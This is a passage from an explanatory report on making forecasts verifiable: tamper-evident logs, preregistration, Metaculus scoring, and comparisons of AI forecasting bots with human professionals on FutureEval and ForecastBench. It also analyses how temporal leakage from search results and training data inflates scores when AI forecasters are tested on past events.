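2. The reader combines h3 and h4 to get h34, then h12 and h34 to get h1234.
3. The reader combines h1234 and h567, which must give the new root.

The same h12 and h3 go into both roots, so the first three entries can't have changed. If the operator had deleted a failed forecast from position 2, h12 would be different and no four hashes would produce both roots. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes.

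The check works only if somebody has an old root. *Hard to Fool* (2026), which describes an automated search for trading strategies, uses a simpler chain of hashes, like Haber and Stornetta's. The chain includes crashes as well as completed trials, and the software stops if anyone edits, removes or reorders a record. The owner of such a chain still has to publish or timestamp its latest hash regularly, because otherwise they could rewrite the whole chain undetected.

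### What if different people see different logs?

A dishonest operator could show one group of clients a log that predicts rising share prices and another group a log that predicts falling ones. If the operator only adds entries to each log and never changes old ones, each client's proofs will pass. Timestamps don't help, because the operator can timestamp both roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that this trick, called a split view, gets around their checks, and conclude that users have to treat the log as a trusted third party.

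Clients can expose a split view by comparing the signed roots they have received. Two different roots for the same number of entries, both signed by the operator, prove that the operator cheated. But clients often don't know each other, so some logs use outside "witnesses". A witness remembers the last root it signed for a log and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Clients then accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. The specification *tlog cosignature* recommends this to guard against split views.

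transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that 15 dedicated witness devices are in use. If readers required 10 of the 15 signatures, any two sets of signers would share at least five witnesses. An operator would therefore need at least five faulty or dishonest witnesses to get two conflicting roots accepted. The people who hold the devices are in different places, but one team runs the network, so the witnesses are less independent than the number suggests. They also don't look at the entries, and will sign the root of a log full of worthless forecasts.

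### What each entry should contain

Nobody can score a forecast such as "inflation will stay high", even if an append-only log preserves it forever. Each field below prevents a particular dispute.

| Field | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Question text and resolution rule | The forecaster can argue later about what counted as a "yes" |
| Deadline | The forecaster can wait until the answer is nearly certain |
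| Probability | A word such as "likely" can fit either outcome |
| Model version | A newer model can take credit for an older one's forecasts, or the reverse |
| Code and prompt | Nobody can repeat the forecast or see what the model was asked |
| Random seed and settings | The forecaster can run the model many times and choose an answer |
| Retrieved documents | Nobody can check whether the model saw later information |
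| Hash of the input data | A rerun may use figures that have since changed |

The entry should give a dated version of the model, because a commercial model's name may refer to different software next month. If the forecaster has the model's files, the entry should also include their hash. The random seed is the number that starts the model's random choices. A rule set in advance should determine it, because a forecaster who can choose the seed can choose among answers. Even with the same seed, a model on someone else's servers may not repeat its answer, so the forecaster should keep the original output. Web pages can change too, so the forecaster should save a copy of each page as well as its address.

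Readers can't check a file against its hash until they have the file. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) gives a hash for its list of 98 test items but doesn't release the list, so readers can't yet use the hash to check it.

### Why the input data needs a snapshot

Official statistics change after publication. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates each month how many jobs employers outside farming have added, then revises the figure as more employers respond. These are its estimates for May and June 2025.

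| Date of report | Jobs added in May | Jobs added in June |
|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2025 | 139,000 | |
| 3 July 2025 | 144,000 | 147,000 |
| 1 August 2025 | 19,000 | 14,000 |
| 5 September 2025 | 19,000 | −13,000 |

A model that forecast the June figure on 25 June used 139,000 as the latest monthly number. Someone who downloaded the series in September and reran the model would feed it the revised number, 19,000, and probably get a different probability. They couldn't tell whether the forecaster had lied about the original probability or the data had changed. The rerun would also have temporal leakage, since nobody had the lower number in June. The forecaster therefore has to save the data file used that day and put its hash in the entry. If a licence prevents the forecaster from publishing the file, an auditor can still check it against the hash.

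The resolution rule must also specify which estimate counts, because estimates are revised. "Did employers add more than 100,000 jobs in June?" resolves to yes on the first estimate and no on the next two.

### A sample entry

This invented entry is for that question. The hashes are shortened here, but a real entry should give them in full.

```
Entry number:        147
Previous entry:      sha256 91c0...7be2
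Forecaster:          Example Forecasting Ltd, public key 5f3a...c81d
Question list:       April-June 2025, item 12 of 40
Question:            Will US non-farm employment rise by more than
                     100,000 in June 2025?
Resolution rule:     First Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate,
                     seasonally adjusted. Ignore later revisions.
                     Void if not published by 31 July 2025.
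Forecast deadline:   30 June 2025, 23:59 UTC
Probability of yes:  0.62
Scoring rule:        Brier. No entry by deadline: 0.25.
                     Entry not opened by reveal date: 1.
Model:               example-model-2025-04-10, sha256 c7d2...10fa
Code:                sha256 08be...4a93
Prompt:              sha256 e51f...92c6
Random seed:         12 (always the item number)
Other settings:      temperature 0.7, one run
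Retrieved documents: 11 saved web pages, sha256 3ad9...f705
Input data:          payrolls.csv, downloaded 25 June 2025, 09:00 UTC,
                     latest value 139,000 (May), sha256 b460...2e18
Original output:     sha256 6f17...d3ab
Written:             25 June 2025, 14:10 UTC
Reveal date:         1 August 2025
Nonce:               128 random bits
```

Until 1 August, the public sees only the entry number, the question, the hash of the whole entry, the forecaster's signature and the trusted timestamp. The timestamp is stored outside the entry because a file can't contain a timestamp of itself. When the Bureau reports 147,000, the forecaster leaves entry 147 unchanged and adds a new entry that records the outcome as "yes" and the Brier score as (0.62 − 1)² = 0.144.

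### A proposal for "nonrepudiable" results

The sample entry lists "one run", but readers have only the forecaster's word for it. Conference reviewers have the same problem, as Keita and Homan (2026) point out in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, because they can't tell whether a table of results came from a real experiment. Authors fill in checklists, but someone who invented the numbers can tick every box. Some share code, but working code doesn't prove that it produced the published numbers. Keita and Homan want conferences to require records that authors can't later alter or deny, and they have built a tool, K-Veritas, to produce them.

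A researcher types "kveritas run" before the usual command. The tool saves what the program prints, picks out the reported metrics, hashes the source files before and after the run, and measures CPU, memory and GPU use every second. At the end, it hashes the whole record and sends only that hash to an outside service, which signs it with a key the researcher never holds. The service also records each run when it ends, including runs that crashed, so the final report shows how many runs there were and how many the researcher kept.

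The public registry held 43 records when Keita and Homan wrote their paper. One covers the training of a small language model, which took 2 hours and 23 minutes in a single run and produced 7,200 hardware readings. Another run lasted 1.8 seconds and produced only eight readings, too few, according to its report, to judge whether the hardware activity came from a real computation.

K-Veritas can reveal that an author changed the numbers or logs after a run. It can also flag crude fakes, such as a claim of heavy training on a machine that was mostly idle. But it can't detect runs made without it, so a researcher could try twenty versions privately and record only the best one. Keita and Homan say counting runs closes "most of this gap", which seems overstated because the count is easy to avoid. Someone who tampers with the operating system can also feed the tool false readings, and the service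 will sign them. Even an accurate record may come from a badly designed experiment.

Keita and Homan accept that determined cheats will still fool the tool, but argue that doing so takes real computation or an attack on the computer's operating system, while inventing a result now takes only a text editor. To address the objection that one signing service would have too much power over what counts as science, they propose several independent services and want reviewers to treat the records as advice. They would make the records voluntary at first and compulsory after an estimated three to eight years.

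### Sealing a study yourself

İşcan (2026), in *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning*, sealed a study without any outside service. The study tested whether a small language model whose answers were checked by fixed rules could work out from written instructions which sensor a machine should use and whether its reading counts as positive or negative. Before creating the test, İşcan set a pass mark that required the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate among approved answers to be no more than 5%. None of the 83 approved answers was wrong, which gave an upper limit of 3.5%.

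İşcan also reported failures, such as a prediction that the rules would approve no wrong answers in a certain group of 290 cases, where they approved four. But the sealed plan is in the study's own archive, and other researchers have to ask İşcan for the files. İşcan says that an internal version stamp isn't equivalent to registering the plan with a third party. This candour is a good reason to trust the work, but readers can't confirm that the pass mark was set before the results.

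*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) has the same weakness. It lists the verdicts on all 83 parts of its 37 predictions, including that only 32 parts were met, but the predictions were kept in a private repository with no outside timestamp. It also prints only the first seven characters of each commitment's hash and offers the full hashes on request. Seven characters hold 28 bits, so someone could create a different file with the same seven characters after about 270 million attempts, which an ordinary computer can make quickly. Printing the full hashes would fix this problem, but the dates would still be in doubt.

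In *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM ...*, Panossian (2026) compared two ways of presenting a psychological theory to language models that had to turn it into a program. Panossian sealed the plan on 4 August 2026 with an RFC 3161 timestamp and OpenTimestamps. A US government service later published the random numbers that decided which test slots got which format. Readers can use these outside records to check that Panossian couldn't have known the assignment when writing the plan. The experiment failed 89 of its 108 criteria, and Panossian published that result along with the original plan and every later deviation.

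### Preregistration and exploratory work

Panossian's plan is an example of preregistration, in which researchers record how they will analyse their data before they do it. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) adapt the practice to machine learning. In their example, a model that predicts whether a social media post will get at least ten reposts can be almost 100% accurate, mainly because few posts get that many. A model that predicts the exact number of reposts from the same data explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tries both can publish only the first result.

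One preregistration template has two parts. Before training any model, researchers record the question, the outcome they will predict, the input variables, how they will divide and clean the data, the metric, and the simpler models they will compare against. After choosing a model but before testing it, they record the method, settings and random seed, whether they have already seen the test data, and any changes to the first part.

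Hofman and colleagues tried the template with six PhD students, who had to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. During training, one student came to prefer a different way of filling in missing values but kept to the registered one. When asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, three described going back to the test data in ways that could have biased the result. Five saw benefits in preregistration. The trial was small and had no comparison group, so it suggests where the template might help but doesn't show that using the template makes published results more accurate.

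Some students worried about the time preregistration would take, and one thought it would limit creativity. Another said it wouldn't have suited an earlier project that had led to useful discoveries about language models, then realised that the project was exploratory and didn't need preregistration. The main reply to the objection is that researchers can explore freely, provided they don't present what they find as a test they had planned. *Prediction scoring of data-driven discoveries for reproducible research* (2022) likewise notes that preregistration doesn't rule out further exploratory analysis. Researchers can register an interesting finding as a prediction and test it on new data. The template also lets them change their plans before the final test if they report the changes.

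Preregistration is easier to justify for a performance claim that customers will rely on than for a week of trying out ideas. Even then, if the data already exist, a timestamp can prove when researchers wrote the plan but not that they hadn't already looked at the test answers. Live forecasts avoid this problem because the event hasn't happened yet.

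## How do forecasting platforms record and score predictions?

A forecasting platform writes the questions, logs the predictions and calculates the scores for many forecasters at once. Readers may doubt each of these steps when a lone forecaster does them. On a platform, everyone answers the same questions under the same rules and no forecaster can reword a question after getting it wrong, but readers have to trust whoever runs the platform.

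### One question from start to finish

Metaculus, one of the best-known platforms, collects and scores probability forecasts of public events from thousands of people, without any betting. Any logged-in user can propose a question, and moderators tighten the wording and decide which questions to publish. Metaculus's *Question Writing* guidelines rule out most questions that would take staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, and users may not resolve questions they wrote.

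A question has an opening date, a closing date and an expected resolution date. While it is open, users forecast by setting a slider to a probability, and they can change or withdraw their forecast at any time. Metaculus stores each forecast with its exact time. A withdrawn forecast still counts towards the user's score for the days it was active.

Metaculus initially hides the Community Prediction, which is the median of everyone's forecasts with more weight on recent ones, so that the first few forecasts don't sway the rest. It stays hidden for longer on many tournament questions because the crowd is more accurate than most of its members, so anyone could earn a decent score by copying it. Some scores count only the forecasts standing at one "spot" time, usually when the Community Prediction appears.

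*When will the Metaculus Community break its worst prediction record?* (AABoyles, 2022) shows how far apart these dates can be. The question opened on 18 June 2022, had its spot-scoring time on 20 June and was due to close on 1 January 2040. Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous" on 26 June, eight days after it opened, when four people had made forecasts.

Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a public question. They resolve it as Ambiguous if the facts are too unclear to say what happened. They annul it if the facts are clear but the wording doesn't cover them, or if the question rested on an assumption that turned out to be false. In either case nobody gets a score, however good or bad their result was going to be.

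Administrators can also clarify an open question, replace a data source that has disappeared and correct a resolution they got wrong. Platforms would struggle without these powers, but the people who use them often know who will gain from their decisions. Metaculus limits this discretion by following the written criteria wherever possible, and it is more sceptical of complaints about wording if nobody raised them while the question was open. For some important questions, it names in advance a "Resolution Council" of one or more people who will decide the outcome.

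Disputes over how questions should resolve still happen. In May 2022, Metaculus (2022) opened a question on whether another of its questions, about Russian troops in Kyiv, would resolve as ambiguous. The 28 forecasters put the chance at 50%, and the Kyiv question did resolve as ambiguous.

Late forecasts cause a different problem. If an event happens on Tuesday and an administrator resolves the question on Friday, anyone who moved to 99% on Wednesday was reporting the outcome rather than predicting it. Administrators can therefore move the effective closing time back to a point when the outcome was still uncertain. A question's record may then include the dates when the event happened, when forecasting effectively closed and when Metaculus recorded the resolution. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) used the recording date when it labelled a set of Metaculus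 questions.

Metaculus records all forecast times using its own clock and database. Its FAQ describes no trusted timestamps or published hashes, so a forecaster who wants proof that doesn't depend on the platform has to timestamp a separate copy. Users would probably notice large-scale tampering, since they know what they forecast and many people watch the Community Prediction. It would be much harder for outsiders to spot a change to one user's history made with that user's agreement.

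### The peer score

Metaculus bases its scores on the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who gave that outcome a probability of 1 gets 0, and the score falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Like the Brier score, the log score is "proper", meaning forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

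Simpler rules can fail this test. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the true outcome. Someone who knows that a fair die has a one-in-six chance of landing on six would expect a score of 0.72 for reporting that probability, but 0.80 for reporting 5%.

The peer score compares each forecaster with everyone else on the same question. If pᵢ is the probability that forecaster i gave to the actual outcome, and N people made forecasts, then

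peer scoreᵢ = 100 × (ln pᵢ − the average of ln pⱼ over the other N − 1 forecasters).

Suppose that Alex, Bailey and Cedar forecast a yes-or-no question and the answer is yes.

| Forecaster | Probability of yes | ln p | Average ln p of the other two | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | 80% | −0.223 | −1.060 | +83.7 |
| Bailey | 60% | −0.511 | −0.916 | +40.5 |
| Cedar | 20% | −1.609 | −0.367 | −124.2 |

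Metaculus peer scores always add up to zero. The platform limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst possible peer score is −691.

These are the scores at a single moment, and Metaculus normally averages them over the life of the question. In its example with these three forecasters, the question lasts five days, Cedar joins on the second day and Bailey withdraws after the third. Both score zero for the days they missed. The final scores are about +95 for Alex, +10 for Bailey and −105 for Cedar. (Metaculus rounds each day's score before adding, which gives 96 for Alex and −106 for Cedar.) Bailey would have scored about 16 points more by not withdrawing.

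A question such as "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" can resolve early only as yes. If Metaculus averaged scores over only the days before the landing, forecasters could exploit this by predicting nearly 100% at the start and lowering the figure as 2030 approached. Metaculus therefore averages scores through the scheduled closing date, counting each day after the event as zero. As a result, a forecaster who was right from the start can still receive a small score if the event happens early.

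### Easy questions and skipped questions

A forecaster can get an excellent Brier score by answering only easy questions. A 99% forecast on something nearly certain usually gets a near-perfect Brier score of 0.0001, but its peer score is close to zero because everyone else also said 99%. Metaculus recommends the peer score for comparing people who have limited time and may answer different questions.

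Forecasters can still gain by choosing questions on which their rivals are weak. The score also depends on who the rivals are, so a score of +15 against mediocre bots may take less skill than +5 against professionals.

In tournaments, Metaculus ranks entrants by the sum of their peer scores and gives zero for each skipped question. Zero is the average score, so a good forecaster gives up points by skipping questions, while a poor one avoids losing them. Ranking by average score would favour entrants who got lucky on a handful of questions. In a spring 2026 tournament for bots, one bot answered 51 questions and came 41st, although Metaculus notes that its average score would have put it in the top five.

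Skipping questions also makes ranks easy to misread. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot came 33rd of 1,130 in that spring's Metaculus Cup, in the top 3%. But only 54 forecasters had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and *AI Forecasting in 2026* also ranks the bot 33rd among those 54, which is below the middle.

### FutureEval: bots against professionals

Metaculus also runs a benchmark for AI forecasters. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), its main bot tournament repeats every four months with a $50,000 prize pool. Ten "Pro Forecasters", chosen for their records on the platform, answer some of the same questions.

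The spring 2026 tournament ran from January to April, with 173 bots and 327 questions. Metaculus picked 100 of the questions for the professionals, at random apart from some scheduling limits. The professionals worked in a private tournament and had three days for each question. The bots had only the last 90 minutes of that period and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. In the first of these contests, which Metaculus' *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* introduced in 2024, bots had 24 hours per question.

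Picking the ten best bots after the results are in would have given the bots an unfair advantage, for the same reason that the best of 27 identical models looks better than it is. Metaculus instead ranked the bots on the questions that the professionals didn't answer, took the top ten and used the other questions for the comparison. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score on each question is

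100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability),

where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. A negative score means that the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
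| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about ±6, inferred from the p-value |

Suppose the professionals gave a probability of 80% to what happened. A score of −20.03, which Metaculus reported for the second quarter of 2025, then means the bots gave it about 65%. A score of −1.25 means they gave it 79%. The improvement between those two seasons is far larger than chance would explain, but the spring result doesn't establish which team was better.

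Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports an even smaller lead for the professionals, with a p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 94% of the time. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, so adding more bots to the team didn't help.

The comparison between bots and professionals isn't perfectly even. Bots could use news that broke after a professional's last update, while the professionals could read and discuss one another's forecasts. Metaculus's software also rejected numerical forecasts that put almost no probability inside the allowed range, so some bots avoided what would have been their worst scores.

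Some bots found a loophole in Metaculus's numerical questions. Airbus delivers a whole number of aircraft, for example, but the scoring treated the answer as a continuous quantity. A bot could get a better score by putting narrow spikes of probability on the whole numbers, without knowing anything more about Airbus. People entering forecasts by hand couldn't easily do this. When Metaculus finds questions with whole-number answers, it converts them to a format that allows only whole numbers, but some had already launched in the old format. The conversion looks fair, although it changes the scoring after the question was published.

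Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 spring questions, about 9%. Annulment often follows an event that the question's author didn't foresee, so the remaining questions may underrepresent surprising events.

Metaculus selects the questions, judges their outcomes, enters more than 60 bots of its own, and chooses the professionals. It also offers those professionals to clients for hire, which gives it a commercial reason to want them to win. The 2026 results at least don't fit that incentive, since the professionals' lead almost vanished.

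### How many questions would settle it?

The spring interval extends 3.62 points either side of −1.25. With 99 questions, this implies that scores on individual questions typically varied by about 18 points, many times the gap Metaculus was trying to measure. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

The width of the interval shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. For a gap of 1.25 points to be just distinguishable from zero, the margin has to fall from 3.62 to 1.25. If the spread stays the same, that takes

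99 × (3.62 / 1.25)² ≈ 830 questions.

Even 830 questions might not be enough. If the true gap were exactly 1.25 points, the measured gap would be smaller about half the time, and the interval would then include zero. An 80% chance of confirming the gap requires roughly 1,700 questions. At 99 questions every four months, Metaculus would need nearly three years to reach 830 and almost six to reach 1,700, and by then the bots would be different systems. The formula that gives 830 questions for a 1.25-point gap gives about 19,000 for a 0.26-point gap.

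Scores also varied more than twice as much from question to question in the second quarter of 2025. With that much variation, detecting a gap of 1.25 points would take about 4,400 questions, but the gap that quarter was 20 points, so 93 questions were more than enough.

If a company says its forecasts "match the experts" after a hundred questions, the test may have been too small to detect a difference. The company should report a confidence interval as well as its average score.

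### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, automates much of the work so that it can issue more questions, releasing 500 every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, including Metaculus. Software uses fixed templates to generate the other half from data series such as share prices.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds give the timetable in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. The software draws the questions ten days before forecasts are due, but the institute publishes them only at midnight UTC on the due date. Entrants have until 23:59:59 that day to submit. A day later the institute publishes every forecast, so anyone who downloads the files has a copy that the institute can't alter. Outsiders have to trust the institute's clock for that first day, which matters little for a question that resolves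 weeks later. New entries join the main leaderboard after 50 days.

Entrants can't drop the hard questions, because a model needs forecasts for at least 95% of all questions to appear on the leaderboard, and the scoring software enters 0.5 for any missing forecast.

Market questions can stay open for years. The original ForecastBench scored forecasts on open questions provisionally against the market's latest price. A forecast of 0.7 against a price of 0.6 had a squared error of 0.01, whatever eventually happened. This produced results quickly, but it rewarded agreement with the crowd even when the crowd was wrong. The current market score uses only resolved questions, which avoids that problem but is slow. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, answered 90 market questions. Two years later, 57 had resolved.

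Copying is a bigger concern in ForecastBench than in FutureEval, because ForecastBench's tournament supplies a market price with each market question. The price is ten days old by the time forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) used ForecastBench's public data to calculate that a forecaster who submitted this price unchanged would score 70.9 on the benchmark's 100-point index, where higher is better. ForecastBench's own test models scored a median of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so even the higher median was below the score from copying.

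Dominus also found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and that none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus describes the market benchmark as the price entrants were shown, but the underlying score uses the price on the due date, which is more accurate. A separate comparison with the older price is less stark: 204 of 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than someone who had simply copied it. Forecasts close to the market price don't prove copying, since two good forecasters should often agree.

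In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI led the table and was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute cautioned that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

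The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from the AI systems, and the institute adjusts statistically for difficulty to compare the two. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected that this was unfair to the humans. The institute acknowledged that its comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

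Scores from different dates may also not be comparable. The superforecasters' published market score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus traced the drop to the index formula, which depends on the difficulty of all market questions resolved so far. FutureEval avoids this problem by giving both sides the same questions at nearly the same time, but it has far fewer questions.

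### Earthquakes and epidemics

Scientists ran live forecasting contests before language models could enter them. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international project that began in 2007, runs centres that test earthquake models. Seismologists agree in advance on the region, the period, the range of magnitudes, the earthquake catalogue and the statistical tests. They then submit either a fixed table of the earthquakes expected in each map square or the model's code, which the testing centre runs. Modellers can't adjust a forecast after an earthquake or choose the criteria for success afterwards, as the Axial Seamount team could.

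The project grew out of a contest in California. Entrants forecast where earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more would strike between 2006 and 2010, across 7,682 map squares. Lee, Turcotte and colleagues (2011), in *Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) test of earthquake predictions in California*, counted 31 such earthquakes. The most successful model forecast larger earthquakes near places where small ones had been frequent. But 17 of the 31 were a large earthquake in northern Mexico and others connected with it, so the five-year test provided much less independent evidence than 31 unrelated earthquakes would have.

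Epidemic forecasts can be checked sooner. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts of cases and deaths in a public repository on GitHub, a website for sharing code and data. Each team uploaded a dated file giving a range of possible values and their probabilities for each state. Software checked that the file followed a standard format, and the repository kept a public history of additions and changes. GitHub also keeps its own record of when each upload arrived, which neither the team nor the hub's organisers control.

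*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared the death forecasts of 27 models. Only about two-thirds of the models were more accurate than a simple baseline that projected the latest numbers forward. The most consistently accurate forecast combined all the teams' submissions in a way similar to averaging. Teams had missed different weeks, so the researchers compared each pair of models only on the forecasts that both had made. This kept teams from improving their standing just by skipping the weeks that were hardest to predict.

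## Why can a test on past events not replace a live record?

Metaculus would need almost three years at the pace of its 2026 tournaments to collect the 830 questions that might be enough to distinguish its bots' performance from its professionals'. A backtest could run the same bots on 830 questions about last year's events in an afternoon. A developer who wants to compare two versions of a forecaster this week has few alternatives to a backtest. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes software that writes and resolves questions for any past date. The paper's first question set has 287 questions across nine fields.

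When a model is tested on past events, the answers are already public. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an outcome can reach the model. The model may have learned it from its training data, or it may find it in the material it receives for the forecast, such as search results. A timestamp on a backtest rules out neither, because the forecaster records the backtest after the event.

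### Date filters that let in later news

Developers usually tell the search engine to return only pages from before the forecast's supposed date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this filter on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They set it to the day each question opened, collected about 100 pages per question from Google, and had a language model grade each page for later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page strongly pointed to the outcome, and for 41% a page gave the answer outright. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

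Many of these pages were old but had newer content. One question from November 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text was unchanged but which had a link beside it to a story about a launch in December 2023. Other pages carry the wrong date, such as one marked as last updated in 2020 that mentions Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an answer by what it leaves out. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that runs to 2025 and includes no war more or less settles a 2021 question about whether there would be one by 2024.

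El Lahib and colleagues then gave some of the pages to an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and asked it to forecast 93 questions from 2025. Its average Brier score was 0.242 with only leak-free pages, barely better than answering 0.5 every time, and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most. They had picked questions for which some page revealed the answer, so leaks would improve the score less in an average backtest. The same model also graded the pages for leakage, although its grades matched human ones for 76% of a sample of 134.

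Saving the pages at the time is safer. *ForecastGym* (2026) runs its searches on the day of the forecast and stores the results for later replays. *FutureSim* (2026) replays 88 days of news from an archive of 7.36 million articles, and the model can search only those published up to the simulated day. But *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) points out that a frozen archive covers much less than the live web that forecasters use in practice.

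Developers can also screen search results for later facts. An audit in *OracleProto* (2026) found that 137 of 10,000 results (1.37%) still revealed later facts after screening. If these leaks are spread evenly, a forecaster that reads 50 results has about a 50% chance of seeing at least one.

### A check that honest models fail

Even when search results don't reveal the answers, the model may have memorised them during training. Auditors often check for this by comparing its scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. If it scores higher on the earlier events, they suspect memorisation.

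Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried this kind of check on five leading models, using only questions that none of them could have memorised. Each model got 332 to 767 questions that resolved at least 30 days after its cutoff. For each question, they subtracted the model's Brier score from the crowd's, so a positive number means the model beat the crowd. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061, so an auditor would have flagged all four.

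The likely reason is that a model knows more about the world just after its training ended than about the world a year later. Zhang and Stadie call this recency, and it is legitimate knowledge. When they compared all five models on questions from the same few months of 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. The original gaps depended mainly on how long a period the questions covered.

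### Why more questions don't help

Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of backtest data can separate leakage from honest performance. Suppose a question has difficulty x and resolves g days after the cutoff, with g negative if it resolves before. Let m(x, g) be the model's average Brier score on such questions in the backtest, and m₀(x, g) the score it would have got from legitimate information alone. The leakage is L = m₀ − m. Zhang and Stadie assume only that L is never negative before the cutoff and is zero after it. The inflation, meaning the average amount by which leakage flatters the model on questions from before the cutoff, is

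B = E[m₀ − m | g < 0].

According to the theorem, the forecasts, outcomes, difficulties and dates are compatible with every value of B from 0 to E[1 − m | g < 0].

For any number t between 0 and 1, m₀ before the cutoff could be m + t(1 − m), which is a possible Brier score because it lies between m and 1. The leakage is then t(1 − m), which is never negative, and the backtest scores are still m. As t goes from 0 to 1, B takes every value in the interval while the data stay the same.

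For example, suppose a model averages 0.10 on questions from before its cutoff. If t = 0, its honest score is also 0.10. If t = 1/6, its honest score would have been 0.25, no better than answering 0.5 every time. With ten times as many questions, an auditor could measure the backtest score more precisely but still couldn't tell these two cases apart, because both produce a backtest score of 0.10. The top of the interval, where the honest score would be 1, is absurd. But even if the auditor assumes that the model would have done at least as well as a constant 0.5, B could still be anything from 0 to 0.15.

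Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a backtest is free of leakage. The earlier questions may have been harder, and leakage may have raised their scores to match the later ones.

### How much is a partial leak worth?

A model needn't remember an outcome perfectly to benefit. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information pulls the honest forecast, P₀, some fraction w of the way towards the outcome, Y:

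P = (1 − w)P₀ + wY.

Subtracting Y from both sides gives P − Y = (1 − w)(P₀ − Y), so the leak multiplies the error by 1 − w and the Brier score by (1 − w)². If the honest Brier score was b₀, then

saving = b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀ · w(2 − w).

Suppose a model with no knowledge of the outcome would forecast 0.6, and the event happens. Its squared error is 0.16. If partial knowledge of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to 1, to 0.8, the error falls to 0.04. This drop of 0.12 is 75% of the reduction that knowing the outcome for certain would give. Moving the forecast only 30% of the way to 1 still gives 51% of that reduction.

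The formula also shows which questions matter most. In this table the event happens and w is 0.5.

| Honest forecast | Honest score | Forecast with leak | Score with leak | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The same leak improves the score 64 times as much on the surprising event as on the expected one, so the number of contaminated questions is a poor measure of how far the score is wrong.

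The formula does not account for the possibility that later information can make predictions worse. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) compared numerical forecasting models trained on data up to different years. In its main US tests, models trained on later data generally made less accurate and less profitable forecasts of investment returns. Exposure to later data therefore does not prove that a score is inflated, though learning general patterns from later prices is different from training on text that states who won an election.

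### Two ways to measure the inflation

To measure B, an auditor needs information from outside the backtest. Zhang and Stadie offer two sources.

An auditor can look for leakage at the training cutoff. Without leakage, performance should change gradually, whereas memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff. If the average Brier score suddenly worsens there, the size of the jump equals the leakage just before the cutoff. This method, known as regression discontinuity, doesn't measure leakage on older questions unless the auditor assumes how scores would have changed over time without leakage. The jump can also be too small, because people have had little time to write online about events from the last days before the cutoff. The cutoff date may be unreliable too, since *FINCOSMOS* (2026) notes that a model's effective cutoff can be months earlier than the one its developer reports.

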